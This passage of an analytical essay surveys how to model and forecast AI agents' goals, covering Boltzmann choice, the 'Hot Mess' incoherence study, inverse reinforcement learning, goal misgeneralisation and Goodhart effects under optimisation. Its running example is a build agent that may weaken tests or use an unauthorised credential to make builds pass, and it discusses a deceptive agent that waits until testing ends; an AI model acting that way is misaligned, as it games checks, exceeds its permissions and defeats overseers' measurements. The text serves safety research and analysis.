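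If the build agent at first wrongly put the credential's value at 1.1, it would use the credential in 71% of runs at a β of 10. No β produces that rate from the true values, since even completely random choice gives only 33%. An unexpectedly high rate of use may therefore come from a misjudgement that the agent will correct with experience, which a modeller cannot represent by adjusting β alone.

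### How the list of options changes the prediction

Under the Boltzmann rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on those two options, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. At a β of 5, the build agent repairs the code 2.7 times as often as it weakens the test, whether or not it can use a credential. If the company deleted the credential from the configuration file, the rule would divide the 1.3% probability of using it between the other two options in proportion to their probabilities, leaving repairs at 73% and weakened tests at 27%. But an agent that turns to the credential only after giving up on a repair would more likely weaken the test instead, so that option would get most of the 1.3%.

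Economists have long known that this property can fail. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) cites a counterexample that Gérard Debreu published in 1960. *LESS is More* calls the difficulty the duplicates problem, in which adding a copy of an option unduly influences the probabilities.

Suppose the modeller lists "delete the line that checks the result" and "change the result the test expects" as separate options, each worth 0.8. At a β of 5, the total probability of weakening the test rises from 27% to 42%, and the probability of a repair falls from 72% to 57%. If the modeller instead listed ten slightly different commands for using the credential, the total probability of using it would rise from 1.3% to 12%. The agent has not changed in either case. The problem is worse for whole sequences of actions, because an agent can nearly always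 carry out the same plan in many slightly different ways.

*LESS is More* discusses one remedy, the attribute rule, in which the agent first picks an attribute, such as "weakens the test", and then picks one of the options that have it. In the build example, the modeller could give the three kinds of action their original weights and divide each kind's probability among its variants, so adding variants would not change the totals. But someone still has to decide which differences matter. A security team might group using the credential to restore the old library with using it to read a log file, while a programmer might treat them as different kinds of action.

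The number of variants can also affect what an agent actually chooses. An agent that thinks of plans at random and takes the first acceptable one will more often choose a kind of plan that has many versions. Language models are somewhat like this, because many different strings of text can lead to the same action.

### Why sampling tokens is different

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token. The sampling program then divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, puts them through the same exponential formula, and draws a token at random. Temperature therefore corresponds to 1/β, but this does not by itself show that a language model is a Boltzmann agent with a known β.

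The scores, however, apply to the next token. They come from training the model to continue text and, usually, from further training on rewards, and they need not measure how good the eventual outcome is. The model's probability of producing a string of text is the product of its token probabilities. The probability of an outcome is the sum of these products over every string that leads to it, each multiplied by the chance that the environment responds as required. Changing the temperature changes the token probabilities before they are multiplied, so it does not have the same effect as making the choice between outcomes more or less noisy.

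Suppose the build agent's plan is two tokens long. The first token is "edit" with probability 0.6 or "restore" with probability 0.4. "Code" or "test" follows "edit" with equal probability, and "library" always follows "restore". Restoring the library requires the credential. The next table compares lowering the temperature with applying the same sharpening to the three finished plans.

| | Edit code | Edit test | Restore library |
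|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 for each token | 35% | 35% | 31% |
| The same sharpening, applied to finished plans | 26% | 26% | 47% |
| Temperature near zero for each token | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| The same sharpening, applied to finished plans | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes the credential less likely here, although restoring the library is the most probable single plan. With other token probabilities, lowering it could make the credential more likely. The Boltzmann rule may still fairly summarise how often a language model reaches each outcome, but a modeller would have to count outcomes to establish that, and could not get a value for β from the temperature setting.

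### Do agents make the same mistakes each time?

Repeating a task many times shows whether an agent's errors look like noise. An agent that maximises the wrong goal should make the same mistake in every run, whereas a noisy agent's mistakes should vary. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) uses this idea to study how AI models fail.

The question came from an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who disputed the assumption that a superintelligent AI would pursue a single goal with great consistency. He argued that humans are intelligent but often inconsistent and self-undermining. He also ran a small survey in which four people listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked the 60 by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal explained their behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for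 intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. With so few judges, this is mainly evidence about how people use the words "intelligent" and "coherent".

Hägele and colleagues replaced the judgements with a measurement. Imagine giving each run a number and comparing it with a target. The bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and the variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average. Then

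error = bias² + variance, and error-incoherence = variance / error

We can score each run of the build agent 1 if it uses the credential and 0 if it does not, with 0 as the target. If the agent uses the credential in every run, the bias is 1 and the variance is 0, so error-incoherence is 0. If it does so in half the runs, bias² and variance are both 0.25, so error-incoherence is 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers applied versions of this idea to probabilities over the answers.

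The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), SWE-bench Verified (500 repairs to real software) and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompts used ten different sets of worked examples, and the model gave three answers with each set, so any effect of the examples counted as variance.

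On every task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty could have explained this, since models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more and those with less reasoning than the median. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. By contrast, instructing models to use a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

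Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions but more incoherent on the hardest. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, and the researchers interpreted this as learning the right target before learning to pursue it reliably.

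These findings are evidence against applying one β to whole outcomes regardless of how long a task takes. A fixed amount of noise at every step might fit better, because small deviations add up unless something corrects them. Averaging answers is one correction. Pooling up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number pooled, but did not change the bias. An agent can't use averaging to correct an action that has already taken effect, such as a change to a shared server.

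### What the measurement leaves out

Bias is the distance from a target, so measuring it requires knowing the target. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals and hidden objectives. They also believe that their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification of the reward, and they expect bias from that source to dominate where training objectives are poor. Their experiments therefore cover partly specified objectives less than any other case. If the company's target were simply a passing build, an agent that weakened the test every time would have no error. The researchers did this work in summer 2025, with models older than the agents involved in the 2026 incidents.

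RobertM, a LessWrong forum contributor, argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent". He also thought it emphasised the results on model size selectively. For Gemma 3, another model family in the paper, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. One of the paper's authors accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

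Sohl-Dickstein, who is also an author of the paper, apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but he defended the paper. He thinks the experiments show that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, and that the relationship with task length is extremely robust. The first claim is modest, and the mixed results support it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a separate objection to the second. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long chain can justify several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model was answering. The correlation would still be useful for forecasting on similar questions, but it would be weak evidence about the effect of long reasoning on an agent repairing a build.

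RobertM also pointed out that the share of error due to variance does not measure how large or harmful the error is. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its high score should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would at least not pursue the same wrong goal across instances and over time.

They disagreed most directly about a deceptive agent, one that hides its goal and pursues it when it can. RobertM said that the paper excludes such agents by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein replied that they fit the framework as bias, because they consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. He is right about an agent that acts on its hidden goal in every measured run. But if the agent does so in a fraction p of runs, then under the 0 and 1 scoring above, bias² is p², variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is p, so error-incoherence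 is 1 − p. An agent that uses the credential in 1% of runs scores 0.99, whether it does so by accident or by carrying out the same competent plan each time. If it waits until testing is over, the measured error is zero and error-incoherence is undefined.

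## Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour

So far, the model has taken the agent's reward function, or a list of candidates with probabilities, as an input. A company with logs of the build agent's earlier runs can also infer the reward function from what the agent did. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, and economists do something similar when they infer people's preferences from their choices.

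The modeller starts with a prior probability for each reward function R. A choice rule, usually Boltzmann choice, gives the probability that an agent with that reward function would take each observed action. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × π(a₀ | s₀, R) × π(a₁ | s₁, R) × …

In a task with several steps, the value of an action in the Boltzmann formula is the expected discounted reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. The modeller therefore has to solve the MDP for every candidate reward function. To predict the agent's behaviour in a new situation, the modeller averages the candidates' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Inverse reward design also applies Bayes' rule, but uses the reward function that a designer wrote down as evidence.

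The example uses the build agent's three reward functions, with the earlier prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a β of 5. When no credential is available, an agent rewarded for any passing build attempts a repair 12% of the time, and an agent with either of the other two reward functions does so 95% of the time. The table shows the probabilities the company should assign to the reward functions after three such runs that all ended in a repair attempt, and after a fourth in which the agent attempted a repair although a credential was available.

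| | Prior | After three repairs without a credential in reach | After a fourth repair, with one in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants any passing build | 50% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Also wants the tests intact | 30% | 60% | 23% |
| Also wants no unauthorised access | 20% | 40% | 77% |
| Forecast of credential use when one is in reach | 43% | 50% | 22% |

The three honest repairs raise the forecast of credential use from 43% to 50% because they almost rule out the agent that would usually have weakened the test. Most of that agent's probability shifts to the agent most inclined to use the credential. The fourth run distinguishes between the two remaining agents, because only one of them would usually repair the code when a credential is available.

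### What more data cannot settle

If the company logged another thousand repairs without a credential in reach, the forecast would stay at 50%. The second and third reward functions differ only in how they score unauthorised access, so each action in those runs is equally probable under both, and the odds between them stay at the prior's three to two. If the prior odds had been one to nine, the forecast from the same logs would have been 12%.

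Behaviour also does not determine the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so a modeller cannot tell from a log whether the agent cares twice as much or chooses twice as carefully. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the modeller keeps each set of rewards together with its β. The ambiguity about unvisited states is a problem because the company wants a forecast for those states.

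CoinRun is the standard example because the agent's behaviour in training is equally consistent with wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end of the level. An observer who starts out 90% sure that the agent wants the coin will still be 90% sure after 100,000 training levels. Suppose the observer then moves the coin, and expects a coin-seeker to collect it 95% of the time and an agent heading for the end to collect it by chance 5% of the time. If the agent runs past the coin once, the probability that it wants the coin falls from 90% to 32%. If it does so again on another level, the probability falls to 2.4%.

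The real agent did run past the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it uses them for something other than the goal its designers intended. An agent that had lost its skills would have fallen into pits or stood still. An observer can narrow down the agent's goal by choosing situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions. But the observer must already have thought of both goals to know that moving the coin would help distinguish them.

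### Goals, mistakes and habits

The calculations above assumed a known choice rule. In practice, a modeller may have to use the same behaviour to infer both the agent's goal and how its choices fall short of it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes their result as showing that some degenerate solutions always remain, which account for the behaviour without satisfactorily identifying the goal.

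Suppose the build agent weakens the test in every run. It may like weakened tests and always choose the best option available, it may dislike them and always choose the worst, or it may have no preferences and follow a habit. All three explanations are simple, because each consists of a description of the behaviour plus one short rule. A more human explanation is that the agent wants working code but gives up too early when a repair is difficult. This explanation has to describe both a goal and a particular weakness, so it will usually be longer, and a modeller who prefers short explanations will tend to reject it even when it is true.

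The modeller therefore needs information about the agent's mistakes from another source. The modeller could watch the agent on tasks where its goal is known, learn how it errs there, and assume that it errs the same way elsewhere. Skalse and Abate mention an earlier experiment in which researchers learned the choice rule and the reward in two separate steps and ran into considerable practical difficulties.

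Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a way to test for the third explanation, a habit with no goal behind it. They call a system a device if the observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by the goal it optimises. With even prior odds,

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a list of possible goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over a set of possible device rules.

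The test case is a triangle moving around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. An agent has one balloon as its goal and takes a best move with probability 1 − ε, and the observer averages over all values of ε. A device chooses its move based on the kind of cell ahead and its own last move, which together give 24 possible contexts. Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each the only best move towards the red balloon. Suppose also that these moves occur in five contexts, two in each, and that the triangle makes the same move both times it is in a given context. Then M_g is at least 1/4 × 1/11, or about 0.023, and M_d is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore more than 99.9%.

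If the triangle instead follows the walls for 80 moves, always doing the same thing in each of eight contexts, and only half of its moves are best for any one balloon, the device description fits better by a factor of more than 10²⁴. This assumes ten moves in each context and a single best move at every step. Orseau and colleagues report that some of their test trajectories fit the device description better and others fit the agent description better. A triangle that changes its goal partway can still count as an agent if such changes are rare.

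The two descriptions differ most in what they predict for new situations. In a context the triangle has never met, the device description gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4, while the agent description still favours moves towards the red balloon. Such predictions are the reason for attributing a goal. But the test compares only the goals and rules on the observer's lists, so a triangle heading for an unmarked corner would look like a device or a very clumsy agent. The result is also weak evidence of how a system works inside. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network simply reacts to the board, but it is easiest to describe as wanting to win.

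### What each choice rule can recover

A wrong reward function does no harm in imitating an agent if it produces the same behaviour, but a forecaster also needs it to be right in new situations. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked what a modeller could learn about the reward function from unlimited data, both when the assumed choice rule is correct and when it is wrong. They compared perfect optimality, Boltzmann choice and maximal causal entropy. Under maximal causal entropy, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, and takes its own future randomness into account.

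| Assumed rule | What the data reveal if the rule is correct | Errors in the rule that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Which policies are best, if the agent sometimes takes every best action | None |
| Boltzmann choice | How the agent ranks all policies | A wrong β preserves the ranking; a wrong form of noise can still preserve the best policies |
| Maximal causal entropy | How the agent ranks all policies | A wrong weight on randomness preserves the ranking |

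A noisy agent reveals more about its goal than a perfect one, because its mistakes show which inferior options it considers nearly as good. If an agent repairs the code in every run, we cannot tell whether it would rather weaken the test or use the credential.

Boltzmann choice is also the more forgiving assumption, because the modeller will identify the best policies correctly whatever the exact form of the noise, as long as the agent gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance. The modeller may still rank other policies wrongly. For example, the earlier agent with normally distributed errors picks a weakened test (worth 0.8) over a repair (worth 1.0) 12% of the time when those are its only options. It picks the credential (worth 0.2) over a repair so rarely that a modeller who assumes Boltzmann choice and knows the first two values would infer −0.36 for the credential.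 Repairing still comes out best, but a policy of repairing 80% of the time and using the credential 20% of the time seems to be worth 0.73 to the agent instead of its true 0.84, so the modeller wrongly ranks it below always weakening the test.

None of the three rules works if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong, because some changes to a reward function affect behaviour in one environment but not in another. For example, the agent's reward might be 1 when the credential works and 0 when it fails, or 0.9 for trying the credential whatever happens. While the credential works 90% of the time, both rewards average 0.9, so they lead to the same choices. Suppose the company then tightens the server's security, so that the credential works only 10% of the time, and the agent knows this. If a repair is worth 0.6 and a weakened test 0, then at a β of 5 an agent with the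 first reward uses the credential in 7% of runs, and an agent with the second uses it in 81%.

In this example the modeller has the right choice rule and all the data the original environment could supply. Skalse and Abate show that the problem is general. Within their framework, nobody can guarantee that a reward function learned under one set of transition probabilities will identify the best policies under every other set. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value without affecting behaviour.

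### How a small mismatch can cause a large error

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor or set of transition probabilities does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, as they had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1. They take the inferred and true reward functions, remove the parts of each that never affect the ranking of policies, scale what remains to length 1, and halve the distance between the two results. Reward functions that rank all policies identically are 0 apart, exact opposites are 1 apart, and perpendicular ones, which are no guide to each other, are about 0.71 apart.

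They prove that if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the modeller cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. For example, suppose the modeller assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and the agent's is really 0.91. Take any reward function that fits the data, and add a bonus of 900 for connecting to the shared server and a penalty of 1,000 for disconnecting one step later. At a discount factor of 0.90, the penalty is worth 900 when the agent connects, so it cancels the bonus and the new reward function fits equally well. At 0.91 the penalty is worth 910, so each connection lowers the agent's total reward by 10, measured from when it connects. If its other rewards are never above 1, it will give up almost any of them to avoid the server. The modeller cannot tell the two reward functions apart from the data, but they make very different predictions for an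 agent with the true discount factor.

Such a reward function is contrived, and a prior that favours small or simple rewards would give it very little weight. The theorems concern what a modeller can guarantee when every reward function is possible, so they do not show how large the error will typically be. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions might remove the troublesome pairs, though the modeller would need to be sure that the true one remains in the set. Their 2023 paper gives the extreme case in which only one transition carries any reward. The discount factor then no longer affects which policies are best, so a mistake about it does no harm. Their longer 2024 paper cites an experimental study which found that unrealistic models of human behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that more realistic models reduced the errors.

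Another theorem in the sensitivity paper covers small errors in the observed behaviour, which can arise when the modeller has seen a limited number of runs. Under any choice rule that varies continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann choice, two almost opposite reward functions can produce almost the same policy. The simplest case is an agent that is nearly indifferent between two options. If the build agent repairs the code in 50.1% of runs and weakens the test in the rest, then at a β of 5 it values repairing the code 0.0008 more than weakening the test. If the logs happen to show repairs in 49.9% of runs, the modeller infers the reverse preference, and the error is 1, the largest possible.

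The predicted rate of repairs has changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which hardly matters to someone who only wants to forecast this agent. But a second program built to maximise the inferred reward will always weaken the test, when it should always repair the code. The theorem is therefore more worrying for people who want AI systems to serve inferred preferences than for people who want to predict the observed agent. For forecasters, the danger is a change in the environment, such as the company tightening the server's security.

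### Goal inference for language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a model that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech. In each scenario, someone who has made something, such as a cake, asks a speaker for an opinion of it. The language model is given the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight descriptions, such as "not amazing".

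The choice rule is a Boltzmann rule whose value is a weighted sum of three goals: to convey the true opinion, to make the listener feel good, and to appear to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. Murthy and colleagues started with a uniform prior over the weights and computed the posterior from how often each language model picked each description. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no, low and medium reasoning. They also followed eight training runs of two smaller open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

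One fitted parameter, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the speaker wants to seem honest as opposed to kind. Compared with no reasoning, it was 0.23 higher with a little reasoning and 0.21 higher with a medium amount. Instructions to be informative or to make the listener feel good shifted the parameters in the expected directions, and by more than the same instructions had in people. In the smaller models, the largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the base model seemed to matter more than the feedback data.

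The researchers tested the fit by predicting answers they had held back. The mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random from a reasonable range. Random parameters are an easy baseline to beat, and the held-back answers covered the same combinations of model, instructions and amount of reasoning as the rest, so the test did not cover new conditions. The weights also depend on the instructions, so a forecaster who measured them under a neutral prompt could not rely on them after someone told the model to be kind. If the build agent is similar, its goal depends partly on the prompt, and the company would have to estimate it again whenever the instructions change.

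In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with a known goal and tested how well it explained an agent's behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a marked square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open floors to mazes. The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in mazes.

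The researchers then changed the grids in ways that should not matter to an agent heading for the goal. They reflected, rotated and transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant difference in performance. The stated goal thus predicted behaviour in these new conditions. It predicted less well when the grid contained a key the agent did not need. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. The result resembles the one in CoinRun, but is weaker. An observer who had seen only grids with locked doors could not have told whether the agent valued keys for their own sake.

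Some wrong moves might have been right on the grid as the model represented it. This was tested with probes, small networks trained to read the grid's layout from the model's internal activity. Depending on the grid conditions, 37% to 88% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves and the decoded maps were blurred. Even so, the finding supports modelling an agent's goals separately from its beliefs, because a modeller who assumed that the agent saw the grid perfectly would have had to attribute these moves to odd preferences or noise.

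In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning to the same language model. They recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 runs in a single 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. Their reward model calculated a value for each state from the language model's internal activity there. It predicted moves by Boltzmann choice among the states that each move would lead to. They fitted it on some of the states and tested it on the others.

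The fitted values predicted 29.2% of the moves the model made when it had to answer at once, and 45.2% of those it made after reasoning. Random guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time. The immediate answers heavily favoured some moves, so always guessing the most common one might have predicted them as well as the fitted values did. The test conditions were only slightly new, because the states came from the same grid, with the same goal.

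The method could recover a goal when the behaviour followed one closely. In a separate experiment with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues replaced only the agent's moves, using those of a program that always takes a shortest path. Accuracy on unseen data rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The internal activity therefore contained enough information to rank the moves by how well they served the task, but the language model's own moves did not follow any ranking of states that the method could find. A richer reward model might do better, since this one looks only one step ahead.

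The belief-action gap in the title is the value the agent loses by not taking the best move, as judged by the fitted values and the beliefs that probes decode from its activity. Averaged over all decisions, the gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 afterwards, although the decoded beliefs about the agent's position became less precise. The gap is a rough measure because it depends on fitted values that predict fewer than half of the moves. Three decisions give a more direct example. In each, the agent walked into a wall, but the model correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked it about the same position in a separate query.

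The text of the model's reasoning predicted its next move much better than the inferred values did. Okcu and colleagues stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose immediately. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, and in half of the decisions the preferred move stopped changing by about the midpoint. The text also influenced the choice. When the researchers inserted a one-sentence claim that the second most likely move was correct, the model switched to it in every case where the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A forecaster who can read the build agent's reasoning as it works may therefore predict its next command without knowing its reward function, but this works only during a run and can't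 predict what the agent will do in next month's runs.

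## What optimisation does to an incomplete objective

Logs of earlier runs help predict an agent's behaviour only while the process that chooses its actions stays the same. If the company trains the build agent further, or runs it many times and keeps the best result, it selects for a high score, and states that the agent almost never reached before can become common. In some of those states, considerations the objective leaves out may matter a great deal.

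Suppose the agent uses the credential in 1 attempt in 10,000, and that doing so always gets the highest score. If the company makes 1,000 attempts at a task and keeps the top-scoring one, the probability that this attempt used the credential is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. With 10,000 attempts, it is 63%. The agent has not changed, and the calculation does not require a distribution over its possible goals.

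It matters that the credential scores strictly higher than anything else. If an honest repair scores just as well and the company breaks ties at random, the winning attempt will rarely have used the credential as long as honest repairs are common. But if the task is so hard that honest repairs are as rare as uses of the credential, at one in 10,000 attempts, about half of the winning attempts will have used it.

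### When the score covers only part of what matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising an incomplete objective eventually does harm. In their model, a person's utility increases with each of several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective (the proxy) covers only some of them. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. The machine moves the world through feasible states towards the highest possible proxy score.

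Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of these four attributes. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Some attributes are hard to measure, especially community well-being, and the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

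| | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and quality start out low. Past the middle row, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in the proxy. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, since lowering it frees resources for something that counts towards the proxy.

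Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for instance, when the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility than the last. It fails if the person would always be willing to trade one attribute for another at a constant rate and the resources allow exactly that rate. Optimising only one of the two would then do no harm.

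The theorem describes where indefinite optimisation leads, so it gives no probabilities or dates. It also fits gradual trade-offs better than the build agent's use of a credential, which is a single step.

They also analyse ways to avoid the loss. If the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. This is difficult because the machine would have to protect many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

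Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the machine off. If the machine may behave in any way that raises the proxy, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee, because it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. If the machine never wastes resources, the person can do better by building the proxy from the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. Small changes are then certain to help, but the person has to revise the proxy before the changes become too large, and the machine must not obstruct the revision.

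Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. At each stage the proxy covers the attributes with the highest and lowest utility per unit of resources, and the machine leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, the machine could first trade diversity for revenue until both were 5, which would raise utility from 16 to 18. Trading well-being for quality in the same way would then raise utility to 20, the maximum.

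### A score with errors in it

A score can also measure the right thing inaccurately. We can write the score as true value plus error and ask how much true value to expect at a given score. Suppose the true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is independent of it, with mean 0 and variance 3. The table compares normal error with error from a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but produces extreme values much more often.

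| Score | Average true value if the error is normal | Average true value if the error is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

With normal error, true value makes up a quarter of any score on average, so selecting for a higher score still raises the expected true value. With heavy-tailed error, selection works well up to a score of about 3 and then gets worse. In that case, a score of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely to come from a true value of 0 and an error of 10 as from a true value of 5 and an error of 5. A company that checked the score only in the ordinary range would conclude that the heavy-tailed version was the better measure.

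Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes regressional Goodhart, where the proxy is merely an imperfect guide to the goal, from extremal Goodhart, where optimisation moves outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of the comparison in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average true value to its level without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit.

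A high correlation between measure and goal gives little protection when the measure's errors are heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a rough rule for this case. At a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% is unsafe, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

The assumption that error is independent of true value is doubtful, because an output that exploits a flaw in the score may be bad for the same reason that it scores well. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption and report that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when goal and error are both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to the broadest reading of that claim. In it, true value is normally distributed with variance 1, and the score equals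 true value except when true value lies between −1 and 1, where a normal error with variance 4 is added. True value and error are both light-tailed, but the highest scores come almost entirely from outputs with a true value of at most 1.

### Staying close to a base policy

The usual safeguard is to keep the trained policy close to the policy it started from. Developers measure the distance by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, it is

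D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

If training raises one behaviour's probability from p to q and scales all the others down by the same factor, the divergence is q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. For the credential, p is 0.0001.

| Divergence over a whole run | Highest possible rate of credential use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 nats | 2.3% |
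| 1 nat | 15.5% |
| 5.9 nats | 71% |
| 9.2 nats | 100% |

One nat therefore allows the behaviour to become about 1,550 times more common. The divergence needed to reach a given rate grows only logarithmically as the behaviour's starting rate falls, so if the behaviour had started at one in a million, one nat would still allow a rate of about 10%. The divergence of a run is the sum of the divergences at its steps, so one nat over a run of 100 actions averages only 0.01 nats per action.

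The fourth row corresponds to keeping the best of 1,000 attempts. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the divergence of that procedure is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats here. The procedure raises credential use only to 9.5%, because much of the divergence comes from choosing among ordinary outputs. A training method that concentrated the same divergence on the credential could raise its use to 71%.

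Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward instead of setting a limit. If the penalty is λ times the divergence, the best policy multiplies each behaviour's old probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales. This is Boltzmann choice weighted by the base policy. If using the credential scores 1 point more than any other behaviour, the best policy uses it in 1.5% of runs when λ is 0.2 and in 69% when λ is 0.1. A forecast would therefore be very sensitive to λ, which developers may adjust during training.

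Heavy tails make the safeguard weaker still. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the base policy. Such a policy produces an enormous reward on rare occasions and otherwise behaves like the base policy. For example, suppose the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Raising that probability to 10/t adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The divergence is 0.15 nats when t is 1,000 and 0.002 nats when t is 100,000. If the original probability were exp(−t), a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

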